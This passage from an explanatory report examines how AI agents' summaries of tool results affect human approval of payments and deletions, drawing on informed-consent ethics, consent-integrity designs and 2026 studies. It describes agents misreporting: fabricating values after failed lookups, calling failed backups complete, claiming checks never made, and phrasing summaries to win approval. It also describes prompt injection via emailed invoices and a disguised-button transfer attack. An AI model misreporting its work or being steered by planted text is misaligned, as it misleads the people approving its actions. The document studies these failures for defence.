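# Human approval of high-stakes actions when an AI agent reports the tool results

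## How an agent comes between a tool's result and the person who approves

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, works through a task by calling tools. A tool is a piece of software with a fixed function, such as looking up an invoice, listing the files in a folder, sending an email or making a bank transfer. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) treats the tool call as the boundary where a model's plan becomes an action observable in the outside world. Many agents stop at this boundary before a consequential step and ask the user for approval. The user reads the request and presses a button to approve it, and the agent then makes the payment, deletes the file or sends the email.

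An agent that needs approval for a payment usually gives the person a sentence about the invoice, whereas a clerk would usually hand over the invoice itself with the payment order. Whether the person can know what they are approving then depends on how the agent produced that sentence and what else the screen shows.

### One approval from request to execution

In an invented example, the owner of a small firm types "Pay the Acme invoice" to a bookkeeping agent. The model does not have the amount, so it writes a tool call, a structured request that names the invoice tool and gives an invoice number. The software around the model, which developers call the client or the harness, forwards the call to the accounting system. The accounting system returns a record whose fields include an amount due of €1,840. This record is the tool result, the data a tool returns to the agent.

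The client now passes the record to the model. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a specification page for an open standard that connects language models with tools, contains a diagram of this exchange between the model, the client and the server that runs the tool. The result goes from the server to the client and then to the model, and the user does not appear in the diagram.

The model then asks the owner, "€1,480 to Acme, shall I pay?" It has swapped the 8 and the 4, so the amount should be €1,840. The model's message is the agent's account, the text in which an agent tells the user what a tool returned or what the agent is about to do.

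The model also submits a call to the payment tool, with a recipient and an amount. The pending call is the exact tool, recipient, amount and other arguments that the agent has proposed to execute. The client holds it back. According to *Tool Approvals*, part of the documentation for AI SDK, a toolkit for building agents, a call that needs approval produces an approval request instead of running. The developer's code collects a yes or a no, adds the answer to the conversation and calls the agent again. The tool runs only in this second round. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement, in which the system saves a snapshot of the whole call and resumes from it after approval, so that no parameter can change while the person decides. The executed effect is what actually happens when the call runs, which in this case is that money leaves the account.

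A single task can repeat this loop many times. According to OpenAI's *Running agents*, the software calls the model, executes any tool calls it produces, and repeats until it reaches a stopping point, such as a final answer. The user is involved when the process pauses and when it ends. In the invoice case, the owner normally sees their own request, the agent's account and the approval request. The tool result is either hidden or visible only if the owner clicks on a line to expand it.

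Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, sort existing systems' approval prompts by how much they show. The barest prompt is "Allow this action?" with no context. Others print the raw command, which most people other than programmers cannot judge. Still others explain the risk, show the changes to a file line by line, outline a whole plan, or open with a summary that expands into details. The sample approval card in AI SDK's documentation is among the barer ones. It shows two buttons and a reason, if the developer has supplied one, but not the command that is waiting to run. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a fuller card with a plain-language summary of the action, an indication of how easily the user could undo it, and a choice to approve, reject or modify it.

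The model often writes the plain-language summary, so a dangerous command can come with a calm-sounding reason, as *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) points out. The Model Context Protocol recommends that clients show users a tool's inputs before calling it, though it prescribes no particular interface. It also recommends that clients validate tool results before passing them to the model, but its security recommendations don't include showing those results to the user.

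### Four values that can differ

The owner's decision involves one payment but four amounts. A deletion has the same structure. Suppose a user asks an agent to free up disk space. A tool lists 312 files, 40 of which have no backup, and the agent asks whether it may delete some "old temporary files".

| Value | Invoice | Files |
|---|---|---|
| Tool result | Amount due: €1,840 | 312 files, 40 without a backup |
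| Agent's account | "€1,480 to Acme, shall I pay?" | "old temporary files" |
| Pending call | A transfer to Acme, for whatever amount the model has entered | A delete command for a folder or a list of files |
| Executed effect | The sum that leaves the bank account | The files that no longer exist |

In an ordinary set-up, nothing forces the amount the owner sees and the amount the payment tool receives to match the invoice record, because the record isn't linked directly to the payment tool. The model reads the amount in the record, then writes it once for the owner and once for the payment tool, and either copy can be wrong while the other is right. The Model Context Protocol gives a similar example, in which one tool creates a shopping basket and returns an identifier, and the model has to copy that identifier into the next call.

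Suppose the pending call is for €1,480, the same amount as in the sentence. The owner approves it, the payment goes out, and Acme is €360 short. The approval worked as designed, but the owner was misinformed. Displaying the pending call would have shown €1,480 again and made the wrong figure look confirmed. Only the invoice record could have exposed the mistake.

Now suppose that the pending call is for €1,840. Acme receives the right sum, but €360 more leaves the account than the owner agreed to. The outcome happens to be fine, but the same mismatch between the agent's sentence and the call would let through any other amount, or another recipient. As Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) write in *Approve What, Exactly?*, the user approves a description and not the call. Here, looking at the pending call would reveal the discrepancy, which is the reason for trusted approval screens.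 Code outside the agent's control builds the request for these screens. In *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026), for instance, a mediating program builds it.

Even a correct tool call can have an unintended effect. The bank may add a fee. A connection may time out after the transfer has gone through, and if the agent tries again, it sends the payment twice and a total of €3,680 leaves the account. The saved payee "Acme" may also point to an account that the supplier closed last year.

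With files, the call usually shows less of its effect. A delete command rarely lists 312 names and is more likely to give a folder and a pattern. Even a user who reads it carefully will not learn that 40 of the files exist nowhere else. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) notes that approval prompts show commands but not their effects on the filesystem, and gives the example of a request to run a setup script. The command is two words long and looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

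The two accounts also have different faults. "€1,480" contradicts the record. "Old temporary files" may be accurate, since the files may well be old and a program may well have created them as temporary, but the phrase gives no number and omits the fact most likely to change the user's answer.

### Reauthoring

An agent reauthors a tool result when it rewrites the result in its own words instead of passing it on unchanged. LlamaIndex's *Controlling Agent Reasoning Loop with Return Direct Tools* documents a setting that sends a tool's output straight to the user, and lists keeping the agent from rewriting the response as one use of the setting. It also ends the agent's loop, so it suits a lookup better than a lookup followed by a payment. IBM's documentation for its agent platform watsonx Orchestrate describes how a tool can address a block of content to the user. The Model Context Protocol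 blog (2026) describes a newer option, an official extension called MCP Apps, which lets the server behind a tool supply its own interactive page for the user's screen. An accounting service could then display the invoice itself. The user gets the model's wording unless a developer decides to use one of these options.

Most reauthoring is ordinary editing, such as rounding, leaving out details, converting units and merging results. The agent may round €1,840 to "about €1,800", which is fine in an answer about monthly spending but wrong in a request to pay. It may leave out a credit note in the record, or a remark that the supplier changed its bank details last week. Software often stores money in cents, so the agent may have to convert 184000 to €1,840 and could put the decimal point in the wrong place. It can make similar mistakes with currencies, dates and file sizes. If it merges two invoices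 of €1,840 and €620 into "€2,460 to Acme", the owner can no longer see that one of them is under dispute.

An agent can also report a failure as a success. Under the Model Context Protocol, a tool that fails sends the model an error flag and a message to help it correct its request and try again. The user learns of the failure only if the agent mentions it. If the agent writes "backup complete" after a failed backup, the user may wrongly believe that the original files are safe to delete.

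None of this requires bad intent; the swapped digits in the Acme sentence are a copying error. But an adversary can also write the content of a tool result. Surapani and colleagues note that strangers can leave instructions for an agent in an email inbox it reads. An emailed invoice can also contain such instructions, and the agent's account then passes on text that somebody wrote to mislead.

### Why agents summarise at all

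Raw tool results are often long and formatted for programs to read. Tools commonly return JSON, which arranges data in labelled fields and brackets. An invoice in JSON can include tax codes, internal identifiers, timestamps and a nested entry for every line item. A list of 312 files with paths, sizes and dates fills several screens. IBM's documentation describes such structured data as material for further processing that the platform does not display directly to users. Someone who typed "Pay the Acme invoice" wants one line, and if the agent pasted in the whole record, they could miss the €1,840 almost as easily as if the agent had left it out. Reauthoring is therefore useful, and switching it off everywhere would give people more text without obviously informing them better.

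The other reason is that a language model can take in only a certain amount of text at once, its context window, and a long task overflows it. Developers then have the agent summarize its work. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) reproduces an instruction telling the agent that its window is almost full and will be reset, and that it should write a summary from which to continue. After the reset, the agent works from that summary. If the summary gives the wrong amount, €1,480, the agent's sentence to the owner and the pending call will probably both use it, and the agent won't see the correct amount until it calls the invoice tool again.

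### What makes an action high-stakes

The stakes of an action are higher when a mistake would do more harm, when nobody could reverse the action, or when it affects other people. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by reversibility and impact to decide which ones should reach a human. Either can be enough reason to involve one. An email is free to send, but the sender cannot take it back once the recipient has read it.

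Effects on others are easier to overlook because the approval request goes to only one person. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent that shares the user's address with one provider while booking a restaurant. The booking fails and the user eats elsewhere, but the provider still has the address. The article also raises the question of whose consent should govern effects on bystanders who never dealt with the agent. In the invoice case, the bystander is Acme, which bears the shortfall but has no say in the approval.

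The stakes often depend on facts that the agent leaves out of its report. The same command deletes the 272 files that have a backup, which is a nuisance at worst, and the other 40, which can't be recovered. A user who reads "old temporary files" misjudges both what they are approving and how much care the decision needs.

Reauthoring can even affect whether anyone is asked for approval. Developers commonly set rules for when to ask, and users have their own settings. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude chatbot offered "Always allow", "Blocked" and "Needs approval" for each permission. A sample rule in AI SDK's documentation requires approval for an administrator's payments above 1,000 and lets smaller ones run without it. The rule checks the amount in the pending call, so if the model had misplaced a decimal point and entered 184, the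 payment would have gone out without the owner being asked.

### Approving beforehand and checking afterwards

Approval happens before an action takes effect. Of the five kinds of safeguard that Wang and colleagues distinguish, only approval halts the agent and leaves the decision to a person. Users can also check afterward what the agent did by looking through changed files, logs or a bank statement, as the software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) often do. Surapani and colleagues want people to be able to intervene while the work is under way and to contest the result later.

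Before execution, the approver can see only the proposed call and a forecast of its effect. Afterwards, the owner can compare the bank statement with the invoice, find that €360 is missing, and correct it with a second transfer. For the 40 files, a log would only record the loss, which is why approval matters so much for irreversible actions. A later check also has to use the records themselves, because the message "Paid €1,480 to Acme" at the end of the task is another report by the agent.

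## What informed consent requires and what a summary can supply

Much of the thinking about when a "yes" counts as permission comes from medical ethics. A patient who agrees to an operation usually depends on someone else's description of it, much as the owner of the firm depends on the agent's sentence about the Acme invoice. Ethicists have divided permission into elements, and an approval based on a summary satisfies some better than others.

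### The elements of informed consent

*Informed Consent* (Beauchamp and Faden, 1995) reports that writers on bioethics often say a patient gives informed consent if they receive a thorough disclosure about the procedure, comprehend it, act voluntarily, are competent to decide, and consent. Beauchamp and Faden prefer a list of seven elements, which adds the professional's recommendation and divides consent into deciding in favour of a plan and authorising someone to carry it out. A patient can think an operation is a good idea without having permitted anyone to perform it.

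Beauchamp and Faden also distinguish two senses of informed consent. In an autonomous authorisation, a person intentionally authorises somebody to do something, with substantial understanding and substantially free of other people's control. An effective approval is whatever satisfies an institution's rules, such as a signature on the right form. A patient who signs without understanding can give an effective approval that isn't an autonomous authorisation, and a minor can give an autonomous authorisation that the rules don't recognise. Many doctors have used the term for something less than either. In a 1982 survey of American physicians they cite, only 26 percent connected informed consent with the patient's giving permission or agreeing, and the majority seemed to think of it as explaining the treatment.

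Pressing an approval button is an effective approval because it satisfies the client's rule and releases the tool call. Whether it is also an autonomous authorisation depends on what the person understood, which the software doesn't record.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a person consents to an act "under a certain description". A man who consents to a doctor's touch as part of a cancer examination has not thereby consented to the same touch for another purpose. When an agent asks a person to approve an action, the person consents to the action as the agent describes it.

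The encyclopedia also describes the need for consent as a matter of degree, growing with the risk and impact of the intervention and with the practitioner's conflicts of interest or lack of supervision. A nurse does not owe each patient a long explanation before a routine blood draw, and a €12 subscription doesn't need the consent procedure for surgery. The elements of consent matter most for payments and deletions that would do harm if they went wrong.

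### How a summary fares against each element

Beauchamp and Faden limit disclosure to material information, which is what a reasonable patient needs in order to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three legal standards, under which doctors must disclose what their profession conventionally discloses, what a reasonable patient would find pertinent, or what the particular patient would find pertinent given their own values. The summary "old temporary files" fails the reasonable-patient standard, because almost anyone would want to know that 40 of the files have no backup. The individual standard would be even harder for an agent to meet. An owner who is quarrelling with Acme over a delivery would want to know whether the invoice charges for it, but an agent that doesn't know about the quarrel has no reason to mention that line. The agent decides what is material when it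 chooses what to put in the summary, before the owner has seen anything.

The encyclopedia counts lies and deliberate deceit as breaches of the information requirement, but notes that patients can give informed consent to a treatment with side effects that nobody has discovered yet. The agent's copying error over the €1,480 fits neither case, because the agent did not intend to deceive and the correct figure was available in the accounting system. Ethicists who ground consent in autonomy would probably say that the owner's consent failed, since the owner lacked substantial understanding, whatever the cause. Those who see consent mainly as a protection against fraud and coercion may answer that nobody wronged the owner. Settling this dispute would help assign blame, but it would not help the owner find out what Acme is owed.

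*Understanding, Communication, and Consent* argues that consent requires the person to understand what she is authorising, as well as to be competent and act voluntarily. The owner fully understands the agent's short, plain sentence. But the owner is authorising a payment, and the sentence misdescribes the debt that the payment is supposed to settle. *Let the Agent Do It?* found that software practitioners understand agents mainly through what they can see. If they can see only the agent's account, a clear but wrong sentence probably leaves them feeling as well informed as a clear and correct one.

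The owner's approval is still mostly voluntary, because nobody threatens the owner, who can refuse without serious consequences. But Beauchamp and Faden also require that no outside influence engineer the agreement, and a summary can engineer it through wording and omission. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), an essay on delegating work to agents, distinguishes summaries that improve a supervisor's understanding from summaries whose only purpose is to obtain approval. It argues that an agent that has learned which reports its supervisor accepts has learned about the supervisor rather than the task. The outside influence is clearer when a stranger has planted text in an emailed invoice for the agent to repeat, because a person is then steering the owner's decision.

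The authorisation element concerns a specific act. If the owner approves "€1,480 to Acme" and the tool call pays €1,840, the owner never authorised that payment, although the software will log an approval for it. If the call also pays €1,480, the amount matches the description. But the owner asked the agent to pay the Acme invoice, and €1,480 doesn't settle it, so part of the description the owner agreed to is still false.

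Retries make it even less clear which action the user has consented to. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* describes the traditional pattern, in which a user consents to an action and that consent ends once the action happens. If an agent repeats a transfer after a timeout, the user's consent may already have ended with the first transfer.

### Why the account alone cannot reveal its own errors

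Suppose Acme's invoice on Monday is for €1,480 and the agent copies the amount correctly. On Tuesday the invoice is for €1,840, but the agent swaps two digits. Both times the owner reads "€1,480 to Acme, shall I pay?" If the owner has only this message to go on, the evidence is the same on both days, and no rule for answering it can approve Monday's payment and refuse Tuesday's, however carefully the owner reads.

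The owner's answer depends on the agent's account and what the owner already knows. If two different pairs of record and pending call produce the same account, and the owner's knowledge doesn't favour one pair over the other, the owner cannot tell which pair is real.

An approver can receive the same summary in two different situations because the agent left something out or made an error. For example, "old temporary files" describes a folder whether every file has a backup or 40 do not. A longer summary would distinguish these cases, but it would not prevent a copying error, because the agent can write a wrong number in a long message as easily as in a short one.

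Software reviewers face the same limit. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific work, discusses an experiment by Wang and Wang in which people gave a coding agent feedback based only on its visible output. Many internal states led to the same output, the reviewers could not trace faults to their causes, and the agent never fully succeeded at a task. The survey concludes that the layer people can observe limits how strong their check can be.

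An attacker can exploit this gap. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the problem for agents that operate a web browser. An action *a* has true parameters θ(*a*): what it does, to which site, for which recipient and for how much. An ordinary confirmation shows the user a description σ = *f*(ℓ, *m*), where ℓ is a label from the web page and *m* is text from the model. Since σ is not computed from θ(*a*), an attacker who can influence ℓ or *m* only has to make σ look harmless while the action does damage. In the paper's example, a button labeled "Save draft" submits a transfer of 5,000 to a stranger. If the confirmation copies the label, the user sees a request to approve saving a draft.

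The argument applies even if agents are usually right. If an agent copies 99 out of 100 amounts correctly, an owner who believes it will be right 99 times in 100, and may be quite reasonable to rely on it. But reading the agent's account and pressing the button doesn't protect the owner from the one amount that is wrong.

The symbol *k* already allows for an exception, which is when owners can check the account against their own knowledge. An owner who remembers ordering €1,840 worth of goods will notice if the account says €1,480, and one whose suppliers never charge more than a few thousand will question €184,000. The encyclopedia describes a medical parallel, the patient who is a specialist in the field and needs no disclosure. But the exception covers familiar amounts, such as the monthly rent, much better than a new invoice, and it covers wild errors better than plausible ones, such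 as €1,480 in place of €1,840. People also tend to hand over tasks whose details they don't remember.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 payment requests and misstates the amount in 1% of them, copying the same wrong amount into the pending call. The owner should refuse those 100 payments, and the other 9,900 are correct. As an independent check, a program looks up each invoice itself and catches 90% of the errors.

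| What happens before payment | Wrong payments stopped | Wrong payments approved | Correct payments held up |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner reads the account and approves everything | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| The owner reads the account and refuses one request in ten at random | 10 | 90 | 990 |
| The owner reads the account and finds 30 of the wrong amounts implausible | 30 | 70 | 0 |
| The independent check runs | 90 | 10 | 0 |

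The unsafe approval rate, the share of actions people should have refused that they approved, is 100% when the owner relies on the agent's account and 10% with the program's check. The check reduces wrong payments from 1% to 0.1% of all 10,000 requests. Knowing that 1% of the amounts are wrong doesn't help the owner, who could act on it only by refusing requests blindly, which would delay 99 good payments for each bad one stopped. If the owner's sense of which amounts are plausible and the program's check fail independently, using both leaves 7 wrong payments.

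The result depends heavily on whether the check is independent. Suppose 40 of the 100 errors come from a faulty summary that the agent wrote when its context window filled up, and the check reads the same summary. The check then misses all 40 and catches 54 (90%) of the other 60, so 46 wrong payments go through. Asking the agent "are you sure?" can fail in the same way.

If the check also flags 2% of the correct payments, it raises 198 false alarms alongside 90 real ones, so fewer than a third of its warnings are about incorrect payments. An owner who learns this may start to click past the warnings.

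### Which comparison catches which error

A check compares two things, and what it can catch depends on which two. In the table below, Acme is always owed €1,840.

| What went wrong | Invoice record | Agent's account | Pending call | Account against call | Call against record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent gives the owner the wrong figure | €1,840 | €1,480 | €1,840 | Differ | Match |
| The agent enters the wrong figure in the call | €1,840 | €1,840 | €1,480 | Differ | Differ |
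| The agent uses the same wrong figure in both | €1,840 | €1,480 | €1,480 | Match | Differ |
| The call changes after the owner approves it | €1,840 | €1,840 | €1,840, later €4,840 | Match at approval | Match at approval |
| Acme billed too much | €1,940 | €1,940 | €1,940 | Match | Match |

Comparing the call with the record blocks any payment that doesn't match the sum on the invoice. To protect the owner's consent, the agent's account of the payment must also be compared with the call, which shows whether the owner is agreeing to the payment that will run. Neither comparison helps if the call changes after approval. Preventing that requires binding, a technical link that makes the approval invalid for any other call. None of these checks detects overbilling, because the tool result itself is wrong, and the owner would need the purchase order or a phone call to Acme to discover it.

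The row in which the agent's account and the call both give €1,480 is the hard case for approval screens, because a screen built from the pending call only repeats the agent's figure. Nothing in the call shows that the debt is €1,840. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes more generally that the information needed to judge an action "may not be located in the action".

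Kodathala and colleagues require that two different calls always produce two different approval cards, so the approver can tell a call for €1,480 from one for €1,840. But the card depends only on the call, so identical calls produce identical cards even when the invoices differ. The approver then has the same problem with the card as with the agent's sentence on Monday and Tuesday, because it reads the same in both cases.

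The screen therefore has to show something from the invoice record, and code outside the agent has to fetch it. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* similarly argues that, in chains of delegation, people depend less on intermediaries if they can retrieve an untampered record and check claims against it. The agent may still have picked the wrong invoice. If it supplies the number of last month's invoice, trusted code will display last month's amount, so the screen should also show the date and what Acme delivered. A call can also legitimately differ from the record. An owner with a €100 credit note should pay €1,740, and a program that requires the two amounts to match would block the right payment.

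### Consent integrity and its origin in digital signatures

People who sign electronic documents ran into the display problem long before AI agents. A digital signature is computed from a secret key and the bits of a file, and is valid only for those bits, but the signer looks at a screen. *Robust WYSIWYS* (Jøsang and AlFayyadh, 2008) points out that a signature's security therefore depends on the machine used to sign as well as on the cryptography. A faulty or tampered machine can make someone liable for a document they never saw, or free someone from liability for one they did sign. Signers often do not control the machine, and others may have strong financial reasons to manipulate it.

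The requirement that the display match the signed content is called "what you see is what you sign", or WYSIWYS. Jøsang and AlFayyadh's method for securing it works directly only for plain text in the basic ASCII character set. Richer formats need a special language to fix their layout, because a document that contains a small program can display one sum when a person signs it and another later, while its bits stay the same. In *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues call the slogan intrinsically wrong, because people never see the bits they sign, only one possible representation of them. An approval screen for an agent's action is also a representation, so its designer has to decide what it must contain to be faithful.

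Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, carries the idea over to agents under the name consent integrity. In brief, the action that a person was truthfully shown and approved must be the action that executes. Weng's definition has four conditions, which must hold for every consequential action:

1. Truthful rendering: a trusted program outside the agent, the mediator, works out what to show from the action itself and never from the agent's narration.
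2. Faithfulness: the display brings out the facts that matter for security, including network connections and their destinations, the running of downloaded code, access to passwords or keys, irreversible destruction, gains in system privileges and writes outside the agent's workspace. It must do so even if someone has disguised the command.
3. Trusted path: the display reaches the person, and the answer comes back, through a channel that the agent cannot draw on, cover up or answer by itself.
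4. Binding to execution: no other action can run under the consent the person gave.

Dropping any one condition leaves a way around the others. Without truthful rendering, the owner has to rely on the agent's summary. A display that prints a scrambled command word for word is accurate but unfaithful, because the owner can't tell what the command does. If the agent can reach the approval channel, it can approve its own action. Without binding, it can get approval for one payment and make another.

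According to Weng, agents differ from the older setting in two ways. First, the untrusted component is the one that writes the description, whereas with a hardware wallet (a small device with its own screen for approving cryptocurrency payments) it is the computer the wallet is plugged into. Second, the mediator often intercepts a low-level event, such as a program starting or a file being written, and has to translate it into something a person can judge. A delete command with a folder name and a pattern needs much more translation than a bank transfer, whose amount and payee already mean something to the owner.

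No program can translate every action. Weng's standard example is a compiled program whose contents the mediator cannot read. Weng therefore defines a weaker version, consent integrity relative to an analyser, which leaves the requirements for truthful rendering, the trusted path and binding unchanged. For faithfulness, the mediator must show every security-relevant fact that its analyser can soundly extract, and must flag as uninspectable or high-risk anything the analyser cannot classify. The aim is zero silent approval bypasses, in which a security-relevant action runs after approval even though the mediator neither showed the relevant fact nor raised a flag.

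This is an honest standard, but a poor analyser can meet it by flagging nearly everything, as Weng's own prototype did with most everyday commands. The guarantee would still hold, but people would have to approve a stream of actions flagged as ones the system cannot explain, and they would learn very little from the disclosure.

The hard case passes Weng's test. The mediator renders the transfer from the call, the display shows the transfer's true amount and payee, the agent can't access the channel, and exactly the approved transfer runs. Acme is still €360 short. Consent integrity ensures that the action matches the approval, but not that it fits the reason for taking it.

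In their version for browsers, Irshad and colleagues replace σ = *f*(ℓ, *m*) with σ = *g*(θ(*a*), *I*), so the description comes from both the action's true parameters and *I*, the instruction that the user typed. Their card warns the user if the instruction does not mention the recipient or the amount. This would help an owner who had typed "Pay Acme €1,840". But "Pay the Acme invoice" contains no amount, so the card would warn the user whether the payment was €1,480 or €1,840.

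Weng claims only that the screen presents the action faithfully, and leaves the question of whether users understand it to later research. Kodathala and colleagues likewise call this kind of approval necessary but not sufficient, because a person can still approve a harmful action that the screen displays truthfully. In the terms of medical ethics, consent integrity secures part of disclosure and ensures that the authorisation covers a specific act, but it leaves understanding to the person. A screen that faithfully lists 312 file paths discloses a good deal, but a user who glances at the first ten and presses "approve" has understood hardly any of it.

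### The comparison with doctors, lawyers and bookkeepers

People often consent on the basis of an intermediary's summary. A surgeon summarises the scans, a lawyer explains what a contract means, and a bookkeeper says "€1,480 to Acme" and waits for approval. Few clients ask for the underlying papers, and their consent is still generally accepted as valid. If a bookkeeper's summary is good enough, one can fairly ask why an agent's should not be.

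The comparison holds logically, since an owner who hears only the bookkeeper's sentence cannot detect a swapped digit either. But a doctor has a fiduciary duty to act in the patient's interest, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a patient can use a lack of informed consent to establish negligence or even battery, so the doctor has a personal reason to get the description right. Economists call this kind of arrangement, in which one person acts for another and may have aims of their own, the principal-agent problem. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* argues that AI agents add layers to it, since one agent may report to another before anything reaches a human, and each layer can endorse a mistake and pass it on.

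The law of human agency, which *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) applies to AI agents, may supply part of what is missing. The paper observes that technical controls can keep an agent from going far beyond what a user wants, but smaller mistakes still happen. It cites OpenAI's Operator as an agent that is supposed to ask permission before any significant or irreversible action. Such a request might be expected to catch a smaller mistake like a €360 shortfall, but it won't if the request repeats the mistake.

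A more basic reply is that approving an action differs from delegating it. An owner who lets a bookkeeper pay the bills has delegated the decision and doesn't pretend to check each one. The encyclopedia discusses patients who similarly ask to be spared the details and to leave decisions to the medical team. It treats such waivers as fairly easy to accept as long as the patient can withdraw them, though bioethicists usually disapprove of blanket consent to whatever the doctor thinks best. A user may delegate to an agent on similar terms, for instance with a spending limit. An approval request is supposed to be more than delegation, but it adds very little if the user trusts the agent enough to accept its word for the amount. If the request exists because the agent might be wrong, its content cannot come from the agent alone.

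So the comparison supports delegating small, reversible actions. For large transfers and permanent deletions, it supports putting the invoice next to the payment order, as careful bookkeepers do.

### Whether more disclosure brings more understanding

A different objection, which much medical research supports, is that showing people more rarely helps them. Even after a plain explanation, many participants in clinical trials don't understand that they may get a placebo, or that the trial exists to produce knowledge and not necessarily to treat them. Consent forms that list every serious risk can become so long that they hinder understanding. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), a paper on social robots, warns against assuming that having information is enough, and treats the ability to take it in as a precondition of informed consent.

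Computer users behave much the same way. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites research showing that few people attend to or understand the permission screens they see when installing an app, and that people tend to accept consent dialogs by habit when these look like familiar boilerplate. A similar problem arises with agents. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a redesigned display helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

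This evidence counts more against long disclosures than against changing where a figure comes from. Replacing the agent's "€1,480" with "€1,840" from the invoice record adds no words to the screen. Adding the line "Invoice €1,840, payment €1,480, difference €360" gives the owner a few more seconds of reading, and the line is material information in Beauchamp and Faden's sense. A program can do part of the work without human comprehension by comparing the two sums and holding the payment if they differ.

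Disclosure may also be worthwhile when hardly anyone reads it. The encyclopedia suggests transparency and accountability as reasons to disclose even where comprehension does not improve, and reports the view that people mainly need ready access to the information in case they come to suspect abuse. For agents, that would mean a link to the original record beside every request. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) notes that an agent's report is often the only account a developer reads before accepting the work, so it is uncertain how many people would follow such a link. Those who did could at least check the agent's report against the record.

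The objection still mostly holds when the decision calls for judgement and comparing numbers cannot settle it. A program can establish that 40 of the 312 files have no backup and show this at the top of the screen, but it cannot tell whether the user will want those files later. A user who is tired or in a hurry may not stop to think about it.

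## Measurements of how accurately agents report tool results

The 1% error rate in the example of 10,000 payments is invented. Researchers could measure the real rate by giving agents correct invoice records, asking for the amount due, and counting the replies that state a different sum. Several studies from 2026 measure related failures, in which agents state values after a tool has returned nothing usable, claim checks they never made, or call unfinished tasks finished. Current models may copy a short number correctly almost every time, but none of these studies separately measures how often agents misstate an amount from a correct record.

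*Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) comes closest to measuring this. Agents answered 158 multiple-choice questions by running PHREEQC, a program that simulates water chemistry. The program's reports can exceed 800,000 characters, so the software around the agent either pasted in a shortened report or saved the report to a file for the agent to search. The agents computed the correct value about as often either way, but they gave it as their answer less often when the report was in a file, which they often did not open. An invoice record is short enough to avoid this problem, but a list of 312 files may not be, because many agent products now save long tool results to a file and give the model only a pointer or a preview. A preview of the first twenty names could easily leave out the 40 files that have no backup.

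### Values that the tool never returned

When a lookup fails, an agent can report the failure or make up a value. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested this choice with 1,024 questions about fictional company systems, such as bank accounts, stock and flights. Each question asked for an exact value that only a tool could supply. The model had to call the tool, which always returned something unusable. A larger model then labelled responses as honest if they withheld the value and gave the failed lookup as the reason, and as dishonest if they stated a value without a warning or gave a false excuse, such as the agent having no access to account balances.

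The main tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 Google model. Under instructions written to resemble those of a deployed product, 14.1% of 688 responses were dishonest, nearly all because they stated a value. The rate depended mostly on whether the tool result carried an error status.

| What the tool returned | Status in the tool result | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|---|
| A server error | Error | 0.0% |
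| A time-out | Error | 0.0% |
| A redacted value | OK | 45.3% |
| An unreadable value | OK | 23.3% |
| Outdated information or an unavailable value | OK | 18.6% |
| A record without the necessary field | OK | 14.0% |
| No data | OK | 8.1% |
| A response cut off before the value | OK | 3.5% |

Some of these responses would not fool anyone. Sethi and colleagues' fabrication rates include both "The current balance is #Zx!!" and an invented balance of $4,182.30. The rates are highest for redacted and unreadable values, where the model has junk text to repeat. An owner who reads that Acme is owed "[REDACTED]" will probably stop, but might approve a plausible invented sum. The rates also include cases where the model read missing data as zero or "none", which could lead the owner to believe Acme is owed nothing.

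The 14.1% is also a share of failed lookups, not all lookups. If 2% of an agent's lookups failed in these ways, the same behaviour would affect about 3 in every 1,000 lookups.

Adding an instruction to give the retrieval status as "OK" or "FAILED" on a line before the answer cut the dishonest share from 14.1% to 0.87%. A payment program could read that line and disable the approval button when the status is "FAILED". Sethi and colleagues also suggest, but have not tested, converting unmarked failures into marked errors before the model sees them. Neither measure would catch the problem in the €1,480 case, because the accounting system returned a usable record and "OK" would be the correct status.

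The tools in this experiment were simple stand-ins. Three other models showed the same tendencies in a smaller set of tests. Only one person checked the scoring model's labels, on a sample of 30 responses, and such labels may be unreliable. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports only moderate agreement between two language models that sorted agents' behaviour into categories, with a kappa of 0.58 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). When the models compared answers with known correct values, kappa was 0.91. A study of misstated amounts could use this more reliable kind of scoring, because it would only have to compare two numbers.

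Agents can also accurately report a tool result that is wrong. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) tested agents with corrupted results from web searches, other agents and code execution. The agents often accepted the wrong content, sometimes after questioning it in their reasoning, and passed it on to users without a warning. If Acme overbills by €100, the agent may doubt the amount and still not tell the owner.

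### Checks that the agent never made

An approval request often rests on an agent's claim about the work it has done, such as "I have gone through all 312 files and none of them matters". In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured how far such claims can be trusted. They gave 12 models five review tasks, including a security audit of a billing service and a check of mathematical proofs. The files for each task fitted in every model's context window. They then compared each final report with the record of which files the agent had opened.

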